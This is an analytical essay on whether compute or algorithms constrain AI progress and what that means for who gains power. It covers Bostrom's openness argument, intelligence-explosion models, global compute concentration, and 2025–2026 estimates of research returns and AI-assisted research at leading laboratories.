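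## Hardware or software as the constraint, and who gains

A developer that publishes all its research still keeps its chips. How much of an advantage they give it depends on whether hardware or software is limiting AI progress. Bostrom argued that this also determines whether openness helps those who already have power or newcomers.

Progress is hardware-constrained when compute is the main limit. Many developers may know how to build a better system, but only those with enough chips can build it, and whoever has more chips advances faster. Progress is software-constrained when the main limit is a lack of ideas. Extra chips then help little until somebody finds a better algorithm, and whoever finds it advances. Developers usually need both chips and ideas, so the constraint is whichever they are shorter of.

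In a hardware overhang, enough compute for very capable AI already exists and only an algorithmic insight is missing. Such an overhang could be large. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a human learns with about 10^24 operations, and suppose that the first AI to match top human experts might need 10^29, or 100,000 times as many. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and its training reportedly cost up to $100 million. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

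### Why shared algorithms could favour the status quo

If everybody has the same algorithms, compute matters more. Bostrom thought compute differed from a secret breakthrough in three ways that favour existing powers:

- It is fairly widely spread, including between countries.
- Money can buy it.
- Governments can control it to some extent.

A software breakthrough depends more on luck than getting hardware does, and it happens in one place. A government that has neglected AI cannot buy an idea it has never heard of, but it can order chips, tax the companies that own them or take over a data centre.

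Bostrom judged that one company or small group is more likely to make a critical discovery than to obtain most of the world's computing power. If so, making computing power the deciding factor ties influence over the future more closely to the wealth and power people had before advanced AI. He did not claim that this would be good, only that openness should appeal to anyone who would rather see AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their wealth and political power, than by whichever laboratory happened to succeed.

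That proportion would give most people very little influence. The poorer half of humanity, about four billion people, owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth, by the World Inequality Lab's estimate, and would have only that share of influence if influence followed wealth exactly. They might still do better than under a laboratory that answered to nobody, mainly because some governments answer to voters. Other governments are dictatorships, so the argument's appeal depends on which of the status quo powers have the compute.

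### Why shared ideas could favour small groups

Openness also removes an advantage of large laboratories. If every developer works in secret, each has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, and Bostrom argues that this strongly favours large laboratories unless the successful design is extremely simple. If developers share their discoveries, a small group may need to add only the last one.

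He illustrates this with a model in a footnote. Building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years has a chance of e^(−rny) of missing a particular idea, so its chance of finding all k is

(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

When rny is small, this is roughly (rny)^k. Doubling the group's size then doubles its chance of success if it needs one idea, but multiplies it by 32 if it needs five.

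A laboratory of 1,000 researchers competing with 100 independent groups of 10 would be 100 times as large as each group. If everyone had to find five ideas in-house, the laboratory's chance of winning would be 100^5 times that of a single group. Its odds against all 100 groups together would be 100^4 to 1, or 100 million to 1. Each idea that became public would divide those odds by 100, so they would be a million to 1 with four ideas left to find, 100 to 1 with two, and even with one.

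The figure of 100 million is the ratio of two tiny chances. If each researcher takes 1,000 years on average to find a given idea, the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of finding all five within a year, about 10 million times the chance that at least one of the groups does. After ten years the laboratory has almost certainly succeeded, while the chance that any group has is still under 0.1 percent. With only one idea left, the odds are even however long the search lasts, because each side has a thousand people looking for it. If there were 900 small groups, the chance that one of them would find it before the laboratory would be 90 percent.

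#### The exception for a hardware overhang

Bostrom claims that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI. A hardware overhang is the exception, because a single algorithmic idea could then start an intelligence explosion.

A victory for the large laboratory could also end in capture, since one organisation would hold the decisive technology. But a laboratory of 1,000 people answers to a government and has many employees who might object or talk to the press, while a group of ten may have neither check. The exception therefore concerns a less accountable group winning, and it matters most to those who trust the institutions around large laboratories.

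The exception also applies only if the winning group keeps the last idea secret while using everyone else's ideas. A group that wanted to rule the world would have strong reason to do this.

In the model, a researcher who has searched for years is no closer to finding an idea than one who has just started. Suppose the large laboratory needs a year on average to find the last idea. If a small group finds it first, the laboratory still needs another year on average, but one of the other 99 groups may find it sooner, so the first group would have the idea to itself for about six months on average. That could be decisive if the takeoff lasts weeks, but probably not if it lasts years, especially as the laboratory may have far more chips to use once it finds the idea.

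Bostrom calls his model too simple to be realistic, and its main simplifications push in different directions:

- It treats researchers as interchangeable and lets a group's output grow in exact proportion to its size. Large teams can divide the work between specialists, but they also lose time coordinating.
- It assumes that ideas are independent, although one discovery often suggests the next. A laboratory that found the first idea in secret might therefore find the others much faster.
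- It makes secrecy perfect in the closed case. Bostrom himself notes that employees and interns carry ideas between companies, which reduces the number that a small group must find alone.
- It assumes that finding ideas takes no experiments. If researchers have to test them on expensive chips, large laboratories keep an advantage even when only one idea is missing.
- It ignores the work of turning ideas into a finished system, which again favours organisations with money and engineers.

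### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

In Bostrom's model, n is the number of human researchers. If AI systems do the research, n becomes the number of copies a developer can run, which depends on its compute. A laboratory with 100 times as many chips then has 100 times as many researchers, so hardware owners can benefit even when ideas are the constraint.

Davidson and colleagues divide AI development into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and how finished models use compute. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). Better chips then run better AI. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories. The additional chips run more AI, which designs better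 robots.

The loops have very different delays. Training a leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve a finished model much faster. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to match the existing stock could take a year. New factories take years to build. The three researchers expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that experts at other companies pass on in person, and chip production needs advanced robots.

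A software intelligence explosion would run on the software loop alone. An AI-technology explosion would add better chips, and a full-stack explosion would also add more factories. If the software loop proved too weak to sustain rapid progress, one of the other explosions could still follow. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates.

| | Software | AI-technology | Full-stack |
|---|---|---|---|
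| Work that AI automates | AI research | AI and chip research | AI and chip research, and chip production |
| Longest delay | Months, to train models | Many months, to make new chips | Years, to build factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Possible growth in effective compute | 10^12-fold | 10^18-fold | 10^23-fold |
| Who controls it | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | Chip and algorithm owners, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry |

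Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles the result, since the next doubling then takes less time. Chip production is the single loop most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that. The percentages are conditional on AI having already taken over the work and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so they are not the chances that each explosion will happen.

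The growth figures are just as uncertain. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one generation of progress, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software alone could produce four more steps of that size, and all three loops together could produce nearly eight.

#### Who would hold power

A software explosion would concentrate power the most. It would probably happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading developers. Whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms would move fastest, and Davidson and colleagues think a single company might get far ahead of everyone else.

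An AI-technology explosion would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies hold essential parts of the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would spread power further, to countries that can build mines, power stations and factories quickly. China and the Gulf states would be well placed because they combine industrial strength or capital with permissive rules. The researchers add that authoritarian countries might have an advantage over democracies, so spreading power more widely could also shift it away from democracies.

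Davidson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a need for more hardware spreads power, but for a different reason. Bostrom thought many people could buy computing power, while Davidson and colleagues emphasise that many countries must help to make it. They also disagree with him about who gains when better software is enough. In Bostrom's overhang, the winner may be a small group with a good idea, while in a software explosion it is whoever owns the most chips. Both could be right at different times. A small group's best chance would come before AI can do the research, because afterwards a richer rival could set a million automated researchers to work on the same problem.

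The explosions could also come one after another. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software progress quickly raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then slows while the world builds factories. The leader would be a generation ahead for a time, but would need foreign suppliers to go much further, and its rivals could use the delay to make the same software gains. If the software explosion continued to a millionfold or more, the leader might be able to dominate before it needed anyone else's cooperation.

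### Access and performance

Better algorithms can help weaker developers without bringing them closer to the leader. Pilz and colleagues express this in a simple formula, in which the performance p of a model depends on the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. This has an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less each year, and a performance effect, where each developer gets more from the same budget. The cost of training an image classifier to a certain standard fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 by 2021. But by then the companies with the largest budgets had moved on to much more capable models.

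Suppose a new capability takes a billion-dollar training run, and better algorithms cut the cost to a third each year. A company with $100 million to spend can train such a model after 2.1 years, and a university with $1 million can do so after 6.3 years. By then, the company has a thousand times the effective compute it began with, even if its budget hasn't grown, and the ratio between its effective compute and the university's is unchanged.

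Publishing algorithms speeds up the access effect, but the richest developers keep their advantage in compute. They will therefore usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before others follow to prepare defences, which is easier in software than in biotechnology.

A large developer's lead can shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute brings little benefit and small developers can match large ones. Nobody knows whether research or military planning has a ceiling within reach. In direct contests, even a slight advantage may be enough to win. A trading program that is slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit, and the same could be true of AI systems that fight one another.

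The leaders have also increased their budgets faster than everyone else. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase at the largest companies. If the first company in the example doubled its budget every two years, it would have nearly 9,000 times its original effective compute by the time the university reached the company's starting point.

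### Is compute widely spread?

Bostrom's first argument requires compute to be widely spread, or at least available to anyone with money. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts the first condition and only partly supports the second.

#### By country

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in March 2025 the country hosted about 75 percent of the performance of the systems in its data set, and China about 15 percent. More recent estimates are similar. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of reports, the research organisation Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI observed in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in supercomputing, now play only a marginal role.

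Smuggling makes China's total AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That implies a total of around two million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using at the time.

The largest sites show the same imbalance. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

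New construction seems unlikely to change this soon. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) added up companies' disclosed plans for AI data centres in 2030. The United States would have 73 percent of the capacity, measured in electrical power, China 5 percent and Britain 3 percent. Chinese companies may disclose less, and companies often change or cancel such plans. Other countries also have very large projects, including a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but American companies are to help operate that campus.

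#### By company

Ownership of AI compute is less concentrated among companies than among countries. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the beginning of 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter. No company was close to owning the "lion's share", which Bostrom thought very unlikely.

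The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
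| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

Frontier AI labs together used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide, so more than half were used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models.

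OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, which supports Bostrom's view that money can buy it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power from SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with it. But companies that rent compute are in a weaker position than those that own it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that control over cloud access can become a bottleneck separate from ownership of the chips. If AI became worth far more than the rent, a cloud company might prefer to keep its chips for itself.

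#### The price of a place at the frontier

Very few buyers can afford a large share of new AI computing capacity. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. A government that wanted a twentieth of the new capacity would need to spend about $50 billion a year, somewhat less than France spends on its armed forces. OpenAI planned to spend that much on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

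Some buyers cannot get the best chips even if they have the money. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that controls on chip exports are really meant to restrict advanced AI. They therefore apply most strictly to the country most able to compete. Washington's view of how strict they should be has varied. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a plan announced in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the United States had previously approved. In November 2026, however, the American treasury secretary still promised to restrict advanced chips.

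China cannot yet make up the difference itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

#### The chip supply chain

The chip industry has several bottlenecks, each in a different place. A paper on supply-chain chokepoints, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, that one company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market for high-bandwidth memory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia a smaller share, just over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, with much of the rest coming from Google and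 Amazon. Like the paper, it reports that production is concentrated in Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

These bottlenecks make compute easier to control, as Bostrom expected, but only for a few governments. The United States can restrict what Nvidia sells, and the Netherlands can restrict what ASML sells. Most other countries can regulate data centres on their own territory but have no influence over the supply.

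### What follows if a few countries have the compute

If hardware constrains progress, sharing algorithms would still favour status quo powers, but in very different proportions from those Bostrom had in mind. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and has nearly three quarters of its AI compute. China produces about a sixth of the output and has a tenth of the compute. If influence followed compute rather than wealth, the United States would therefore have a much larger share of it, and most other governments would have hardly any, even if they were rich and well established.

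Openness would do more to balance power between companies than between countries. If everyone had the same algorithms and performance depended only on compute, Google could not easily dominate its rivals, which would together have three times as much compute. The United States would have seven times as much as China and more than twice as much as the rest of the world combined. *Artificial Intelligence* finds a similar pattern among developers of frontier models. It measures concentration with an index that adds up the squares of percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index is about 500 when the paper counts models by company and over 5,000 when it counts by country.

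This weakens Bostrom's claim about small-group capture. Shared algorithms would make it harder for one company to monopolise advanced AI, but they would protect much less against someone who had captured the American state, because that person could take control of most of the competing companies and most of their chips.

If one country has most of the compute, publishing algorithms cannot create many equal contenders around the world, which weakens the claim that openness makes a singleton less likely. The strongest remaining check on a singleton may be the supply chain. As long as progress depends on new chips, the United States needs Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and each could refuse to cooperate with a bid for world domination. But a refusal would take many months to have much effect, since existing chips would keep working. In a software explosion, the leader might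 no longer need its suppliers by then.

Compute could also become more concentrated among companies. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start out using 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent, though they might still be renting it. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without an economic transformation, because investment is already so high.

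A hardware overhang remains an exception even though compute is concentrated. A training run of 10^24 operations would take roughly a month on 1,000 H100s. The five largest owners had 71 percent of the world's chips at the end of 2025, but the rest had nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for thousands of such runs at once. If one idea made it possible to build very capable AI with a run of that size, a small group could find the chips to do it, though the owners of the largest data centres could run far more copies once they had the idea too.

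*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would address unequal access to hardware, which publishing research does not. It may not be enough, however, because a data centre's location does not determine who owns it or who may use it. A host country could seize an American data centre on its soil, but it would still depend on foreign companies for the next generation of chips. To have lasting influence, it would need its own claim on the computing time, or control of something that the chipmakers could not easily replace.

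## Evidence on which constraint binds

How long the leading country would need its foreign chip suppliers during an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI software can improve using existing chips. For software to improve greatly without more chips, automated researchers would have to make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments and find new ideas faster than ideas become harder to find. Economists have recently tried to estimate whether they could do both, from very little data.

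### Replacing experiments with thought

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each would get a thousandth of the computing power. The extra researchers would still be useful if they chose their experiments better or learned as much from smaller ones. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another.

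Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and research labour L into total research effort F, using a standard formula in which σ is constant:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows if the two weights are equal and compute stays fixed.

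| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 250,000-fold |

Fixed compute caps research effort, no matter how many researchers there are, when σ is below 1 but not when it is 1 or higher.

Even without a ceiling, progress can still die out, because ideas may get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms of quality A improve at the speed θA^φF^λ, where F is research input and θ is a constant. The lower φ is, the more research each further percentage gain takes as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows along with A.

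If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, but if σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, for example, growth would be explosive if σ were 2 but not if it were 0.5. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause explosive growth without AI. The argument over a software intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on σ.

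### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can replace staff, from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace staff with compute will respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will not. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

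The first version of the model counts all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute are then good substitutes, so an explosion on fixed hardware is possible.

The second version assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, and each one needs more compute as the largest models grow. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

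Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the result. It changes the result completely, which is a good reason to doubt that version. The second version relies on weaker data. According to a news report, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed a lot.

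The ratio may also be wrong for OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The two sources may define research differently. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but a gap this large suggests that nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

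The first estimate is also more fragile than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call their results "qualitatively similar" across such checks, but an estimate below 1 implies that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. Many of their salary figures come from job advertisements and similar sources, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. Labour and compute grew together in these years, so the data include no case close to a thousandfold rise in labour on fixed hardware.

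Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about software. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, they note that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. This gain does not relieve the constraint in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because a more efficient algorithm improves the experiments and the largest training run equally. If every new idea has to work at the scale of the largest run, the laboratory can still run only as many full-scale tests as before.

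The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. In the model, a fixed reduction in compute per test leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, and there is no evidence yet on whether they would.

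### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The second condition concerns the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate returns of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based mainly on computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares this with other published estimates, including 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. Differences of this size greatly change the pace of progress. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took three months. It assumes that AI does all the research, that no work is duplicated, and that compute for experiments is never short.

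| Returns to research | Source of the figure | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range | About 4,500 years |
| 0.83 | Chess programs | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's central estimate | 19 months |
| 1.89 | Language models | 10 months |
| 3.6 | Top of Davidson and Houlden's range | 8 months |

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a summary of Davidson and Houlden's paper, gives about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. At recent rates, three years of progress is about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The EA Forum version calls the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and reports little confidence in the specific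 numbers. Most of the central estimates of returns are above 1, which favours the software case, but the ranges are wide enough to include both an explosion and near-stagnation.

### How fast algorithms improve, and how much that depends on scale

Estimates of returns depend on how fast algorithms have been improving, which researchers also disagree about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a threefold yearly gain, but only for the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other estimates of the rate, as does Tadepalli.

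| What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| The whole process, including work after the main training run | 3.5-fold, or 10-fold in a later estimate published by Epoch AI |
| Compute to run open-weight models at a fixed score on difficult science questions | 3.2-fold |
| Training gains that small and large runs share equally | 1.09-fold |

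Over three years, a tenfold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 1,000, a threefold gain by 27 and a 1.09-fold gain by 1.3. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, ninefold to 900-fold a year, but this also reflects cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and models trained for longer so that they cost less to run.

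The lowest figure in the table comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to today's largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700. The other changes, which would have helped a small run just as much, contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the 11 years.

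This finding counts against rapid progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues show why with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic efficiency to 1,000 changes nothing, but also doubling training compute to 200 raises capability to 40,000. In this case, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before those algorithms improved capability.

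The problem may be smaller than history suggests, however. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. They might find others if the supply of chips stopped growing. University laboratories, which have few chips, already find some. Gundlach and his colleagues therefore give strong evidence about how software has improved so far, but weaker evidence about how it would improve if hardware stood still.

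### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In the usual models, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do.

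In his model, AI can improve in two ways. Its capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Its efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The numbers of people and chips are fixed. An explosion happens only if

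λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

As before, λ falls as more work is duplicated, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1. He calls the left side of the first inequality the efficiency returns and the left side of the second the capability returns. The lower of the two eventually determines how fast AI progresses.

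Greater efficiency alone is not enough because people become the bottleneck. At Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If it could do 90 percent of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Expanding what AI can do is also not enough by itself, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 people, teaching the AI new tasks does not raise that to 2,000.

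Tadepalli then estimated both returns from recent trends:

- **Efficiency returns: 1.07.** He averages several estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, at a time when staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year.
- **Capability returns: 3.45.** He uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of this growth to software.

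He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate it. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of cases, a result he considers more robust. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning everything else.

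The capability figure seems too high. To convert time horizons into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli estimated how much research work consists of long tasks, using only 15 tasks longer than four hours. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, so that work would shrink by more than 90 percent a year. This is hard to reconcile with the large part that people still play at the leading laboratories. METR's tasks are also clearly scoped and automatically scored, unlike much real research. Including tasks of one to four hours in the calculation lowers the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

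The efficiency figure could easily fall on either side of the threshold. Tadepalli considers the estimate based on the cost of running AI models closest to what the model needs, and using it alone would give returns of 1.36. Using only the gains that do not depend on scale would give about 0.1. Counting experimental compute as a research input, which he does only at the top of his range for input growth, would lower the main estimate to 0.8.

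The model otherwise omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls a critical limitation. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, progress on fixed hardware would stall even in the 49 percent of cases where both of his conditions hold. The model could also understate progress, because it leaves out the possibility of AI automating all research and treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only an efficiency gain.

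### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the gain in research productivity from a more capable model, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate even without more researchers or chips.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

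Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15 percent a point, research productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold between the two. In a survey in the system card for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, or 9 percent a point. Cunningham and his colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, or 2 to 4 percent a point.

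They conclude that AI progress was not accelerating by itself over this period, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent that Anthropic's survey implies. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent jump, because the latest models may have contributed much more per point than earlier models.

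A direct test of AI agents points to diminishing returns. In July 2026, METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered only one narrow task, and better agents may keep making progress for longer.

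#### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures show a huge rise in how much they use AI for research.

| Measure | Change | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported |
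| Productivity of Anthropic's researchers with Claude | About 4-fold | Anthropic's staff, self-reported |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally | 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, self-reported in July 2026 |
| Growth of benchmark scores at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 | METR, using access that Anthropic provided |

To calculate the share of research that Claude leads, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. It used its own models for the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published only the totals. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress because AI can write a lot of unimportant code. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in spending shows that the company values AI's help, but it doesn't measure discoveries.

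METR's figure is the only one in the table that measures the pace of progress itself, and it is just short of a doubling. It does not show a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI raises the pace once and the pace then stays level, there is no explosion. Some of the gain may also come from the laboratories' growing supply of chips.

Speedups of this size are too small to show whether labour can replace compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, a fourfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 1.6 if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, by 2 if it is 1 and by 2.25 if it is 2. The data are so rough that METR's 1.9 could fit any of these. The three cases differ greatly only once labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, and an intelligence explosion might already have begun by then.

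### What this means for the concentration of power

The evidence from 2026 somewhat favours the hardware case for now. The feedback loop appears too weak to sustain itself, agents run out of easy improvements, and most past gains in training efficiency needed larger runs. While this remains true, the countries that help make new chips keep their influence. However, modest changes in a few uncertain numbers would be enough to support the software case, in which power would be most concentrated.

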